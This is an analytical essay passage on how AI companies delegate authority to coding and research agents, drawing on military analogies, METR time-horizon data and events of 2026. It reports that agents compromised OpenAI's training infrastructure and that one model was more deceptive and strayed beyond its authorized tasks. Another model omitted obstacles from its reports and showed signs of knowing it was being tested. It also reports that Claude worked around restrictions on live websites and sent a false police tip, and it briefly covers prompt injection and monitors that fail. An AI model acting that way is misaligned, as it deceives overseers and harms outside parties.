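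Anthropic entered that contest and was not selected. It had also taken on classified work early and had told its staff about it. But it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said language models were not ready. The Pentagon replied that it doesn't conduct such surveillance and already has a policy on autonomous weapons. Manson reports that the two sides came close to a deal, and that the talks depended partly on the word "appropriate" in that policy. Anthropic thought the word could allow weapons that a person only supervises.

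On 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Claude was already part of Maven, and the military used it in the war anyway. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that a company able to influence its models during a war is a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

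The government has a fair point that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights. But makers usually defend their products against users' complaints, as Newport's engineers did with their torpedo, and here Anthropic was warning a customer that its own product was not ready for a particular job. A buyer who punishes such warnings will probably hear fewer of them. Anthropic's limits would also have been hard to enforce, because a company can see little of how the military uses its model on classified networks.

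Other companies, including Google, were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Google had left Maven eight years earlier because its employees protested.

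## How AI companies widen what their own agents may do

Anthropic was cautious about how the Pentagon used Claude, but relies heavily on AI in its own work. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its production software, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*. AI companies use agents earlier and more heavily than most of their customers, so they are a good place to see how an agent's authority grows inside an organization. But most of the figures come from the companies, which also sell the agents.

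An agent that works on software usually gains authority in four steps. Take an engineer whose company's web page loads slowly.

1. The agent suggests code. It points out a slow database query and offers a replacement, which the engineer copies in or ignores.
2. The agent edits with approval. It asks before it changes each file or runs each command.
3. The agent runs unattended. It rewrites the query, tests the page and tries again until the page is fast, while the engineer does something else and can interrupt.
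4. The agent directs other agents. It has one look for slow queries, another rewrite them and a third run the tests, and then gives the engineer a summary.

The first three steps match levels of authority a ship's gun can have: advising, acting after approval, and acting unless stopped. The fourth may not raise any agent's formal authority, but the engineer now knows only what one agent reports about the others' work.

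Companies most often publish the share of their code that AI writes, which reveals little about these steps. At Google, that share rose from 25% of new code in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google says its developers review all of this code, so every agent could still be on the second step. Managers also push such numbers up. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes internal documents in which Meta aimed to have agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by late 2025, and a team can meet such a target without anyone knowing whether the agents help.

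### When people stop approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

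These users had all signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic had first released Claude Code to the public that February. The fourth date, when a tool may act without approval of each action, therefore came within about a year of the first. The Predator was never given that permission in the 24 years between its first flight and its retirement. A bad code change is usually easy to undo, and an engineer can delegate by changing a setting, without needing a committee's approval.

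Anthropic describes the rise from 20% to 40% as a steady accumulation of trust. That is probably part of it, but people who dislike the tool tend to stop using it long before their 750th session, so some of the rise may come from who stayed rather than from people changing their minds.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching the agent. The higher rate also fits the change in method, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Others happened because the agent was slow or had already done enough. If the same proportion holds for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3 turns out of 100,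 but the study can't show how many turns needed correcting.

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's requests. Like a log of approvals in Maven, that figure doesn't show whether users read the requests carefully or had stopped reading them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users who face constant requests for approval develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. They could already avoid the requests by confining the agent to a sealed-off workspace, which takes effort to set up, or by turning off all the checks, which is unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a compromise that lets the agent continue without asking while software tries to block dangerous actions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that this is better than asking people to approve everything, but points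 to a result in which auto mode would have failed to prevent a dangerous action in 11% of cases.

Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Long tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent recognizes its own uncertainty. The Patriot's software did not warn its crew of any uncertainty when it labelled a British Tornado as a missile.

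Only 0.8% of customers' agent actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They compared its classifications with internal data where they could, but otherwise Claude was judging its own actions, a weakness like that of Newport's depth recorder.

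Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That is a good reason for those engineers to intervene less, but a weaker one for a hospital or a bank, which would give the agent different work and might lack staff able to spot its mistakes.

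### More agents than people

At OpenAI, agents worked fewer total hours than the research staff until June 2026. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). More researchers were also running four or more agents at once, counting those that other agents had started.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures running time and not useful output. An agent that spends a night going in circles adds a full workday to the total. People also still steered much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

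OpenAI's researchers now ask colleagues for technical help less often. Posts in one of the main support channels fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding help sessions because so few people came. This saves time, but it also means fewer people practise diagnosing faults in systems they may one day have to repair without an agent.

Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI carried out 91.3% of code changes, but that only 11.9% of requests to merge a change into the shared code were fully autonomous. The company counted a request as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, a measure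 that doesn't cover how carefully anyone read the code.

A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, though the term often suggests AI that improves itself unaided. Even in that narrower sense, his remark is hard to reconcile with October's finding of no significant speed-up. The October report deserves more weight because it came with a method and figures, whereas the interview came during a run of product launches.

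### Time horizons

Companies have a strong reason to delegate more to their agents, because the agents keep getting better. The best-known measure of this improvement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

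In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated a doubling time of seven months.

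A 27-hour horizon measures the human labour that a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone, and the model usually finishes much faster (METR, 2026). It is also based on a 50% success rate, which is a poor standard for most jobs. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks and runs the same risk of a task-ending mistake in each hour's worth of a task. It will then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly 9 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. The true figures are probably lower, because horizons at 80% success in the 2025 paper were about five times shorter than at 50%, not three times shorter as in this calculation.

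METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It also says METR's tasks are "cleaner" than real work, with clearer goals and automatic scoring.

Statistical checks support METR's time horizon trend more than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal proportional increases in the horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally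 difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Judgment is harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the models are improving here too, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones.

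The companies' own records give much lower figures than the benchmark. On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report on how its staff use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the report found that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such records with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. The estimated length of task that agents can complete with 80% success was 33 times the length found inside OpenAI and 41 times the length found inside Google.

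Part of this gap comes from how people work. Staff give agents some tasks that are vague or impossible, and if a researcher redirects an agent after five minutes, the agent hasn't completed the task alone, even if it would have finished it without help. A manager deciding how much to delegate also has to deal with vague tasks and researchers who step in early, so the internal records are a better guide to that decision. METR's chart is better for comparing models over time.

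According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also assessed Anthropic and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing research. The plausible range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would cancel out the benefit of more AI labour, though a shortage could still limit that benefit later. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

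None of these measures covers what happens when an agent fails. If a model fails half its tasks by stopping and reporting an error, a company can safely let it run all night. A model that fails one task in a hundred by deleting a customer's database needs much closer supervision, even if its time horizon is far longer.

### Three decisions that slowed delegation

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down part of the system it uses for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored that part with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) on the newest models it planned to release. It extended its monitoring and began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

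On 7 August, OpenAI moved work on one model, Astra, into more secure environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59.2%, but researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models. By OpenAI's figures, total computing power in the workloads it analysed fell by only about 2%. Moving the work to weaker models probably lowered the risk, but the episode suggests that restricting one model does little to slow a company down.

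Seven weeks later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that Astra fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

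In mid-November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Instructions that OpenAI added to its coding agent substantially reduced those omissions. According to its safety report, the model also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. This makes the good results less reliable, since a model that recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere.

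The decision still compares well with the US Navy's handling of its torpedo, because OpenAI's leaders acted on bad results about their own product before customers complained. But whether to act was up to those leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. All three are part of the company that wants to sell the model.

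Anthropic reversed course on 9 October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

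One of Anthropic's models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic broadly suspended its agents' internet access during evaluations, accepting that this would make realistic testing harder. The suspension did not cover ordinary internal use, where some of the unintended actions had happened.

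### The people who left

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed in part. He personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

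By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). It had just shelved a model, which supports the second claim. But a company can make one cautious decision and still discourage people from raising doubts, and Robinson had seen how OpenAI wrote the reports that outsiders rely on.

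The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further on 8 October and urged staff who care about safety to leave the leading companies. His argument is strongest if these employees mainly make the companies look responsible. However, both companies could slow down only after someone inside noticed the problem. The theory of threat rigidity predicts that leaders under pressure listen to a narrower range of information, and if staff with doubts have left, those leaders may hear even less bad news.

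Some of OpenAI's own leaders have doubts about rapid AI development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called AI an "alien mind" and hoped for a slowdown. The same week, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How far the likeness to war goes

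AI companies resemble armies at war in some respects. Rivals may overtake them within months, and investors expect growth, especially at Anthropic since its record share offering in November. The companies also cite danger as a reason to build more capable systems, which OpenAI says are needed to protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. In terms of the decision formula, a company that keeps people in charge expects to lose ground to one that doesn't.

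AI companies set most of their own deadlines, so the pressure on them is real but not strictly existential, unless their leaders sincerely believe that a few months' delay would ruin them. OpenAI cancelled its October launch and was still one of the leading companies in November, whereas a crew with a missile two minutes away can't postpone its arrival. A navy that sets an unreliable gun to automatic may also lose its own ship, while an AI company's mistake can fall on outsiders, as when the Philadelphia police had to deal with a false tip from Claude.

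Feedback is much faster in a software company than it was for the wartime torpedo. Anthropic could use nearly a million agent actions in a single analysis, hundreds of times the number of torpedoes that American submarines fired in 1942. The people who build the agents also use them every day, so faults that annoy engineers get attention quickly, whereas Newport's designers never had to go to sea with their torpedo. But fast feedback helps only with faults that someone notices. Engineers can see within minutes that code has failed its tests, but the false tip went undetected or unreported for two months.

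AI agents also change faster than weapons do. Google has launched four Gemini 4 models, and under the 3/n rule each one has to build its own failure-free record. GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model from an experienced developer, still behaved worse in important ways, so users can't assume the next version will deserve as much trust as the last.

AI companies also face adversaries. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Even if an agent has performed perfectly on honest web pages, that is little evidence of how it will handle these attacks.

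### Will caution or competition set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect agents to gain authority slowly wherever errors have serious consequences. They distinguish between inventing a technology, building products with it and changing how people work. They think the last is the slowest, because organizations have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and settle who is liable. In hospitals, courts and power stations, users and regulators will also want evidence from real use, which takes time to collect however quickly the models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to remain in control and to spend more of their working time supervising AI.

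In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues expect competition to push people out of decisions one step at a time. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, organizations that keep people in them will lose to those that don't. People then lose the influence that came from being needed. This can happen without any AI seizing power, and each step can look sensible to the manager who takes it.

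The way agents have spread so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's customer data, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Mistakes in software are also usually the easiest to undo. DeepMind's 88% supports their view too, as does the models' weakness in judgment, which Kapoor told MIT Technology Review did not surprise him. Utah's staged approvals for AI prescriptions are a small example of the caution the two expect.

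Kulveit's side can reply that caution depends on who is harmed by the errors. Maven spread quickly through the American armed forces even though a mistake could kill dozens of people, because the people at risk were not the ones choosing the software. Slow adoption would not refute the argument either, since the argument is about the direction of change rather than its speed. At OpenAI, agents' working time overtook people's and within about three months was three times as long. The company's chief scientist wanted a slowdown but the company went ahead, which is roughly what the theory predicts for people who dislike a race but fear losing it.

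Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that companies do take authority back from their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, and competition did not stop them. Competition can even reward caution. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its California permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner later closed the service, while the more careful Waymo expanded. Competition rewarded caution in that case because the accident was visible and a regulator could withdraw the permit. But nobody outside an AI company sees most of what its agents do, and OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to resume.

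Governments compete with each other, but unlike companies they can't go bankrupt, and they can require a human decision by law, as the Senate's defence bill would for nuclear weapons. Officials also answer to courts and voters, so Narayanan and Kapoor would expect them to move more slowly than companies. After its dispute with Anthropic, however, the Pentagon turned to suppliers that accepted its terms. If agents take over more of the planning, a state will need fewer people who might refuse an order. A small Maven team that does the work of a much larger targeting cell has fewer people who could notice a mistake or object to it.

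On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a breakthrough model to develop its successor, according to Huxiu, which is sceptical and says that talk of superhuman AI serves the companies' interests. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90. A company that waited alone could fall behind by roughly that much, if using the newest model speeds up research. Amodei's proposal would remove that disadvantage among American companies, but it would not bind a developer in China.
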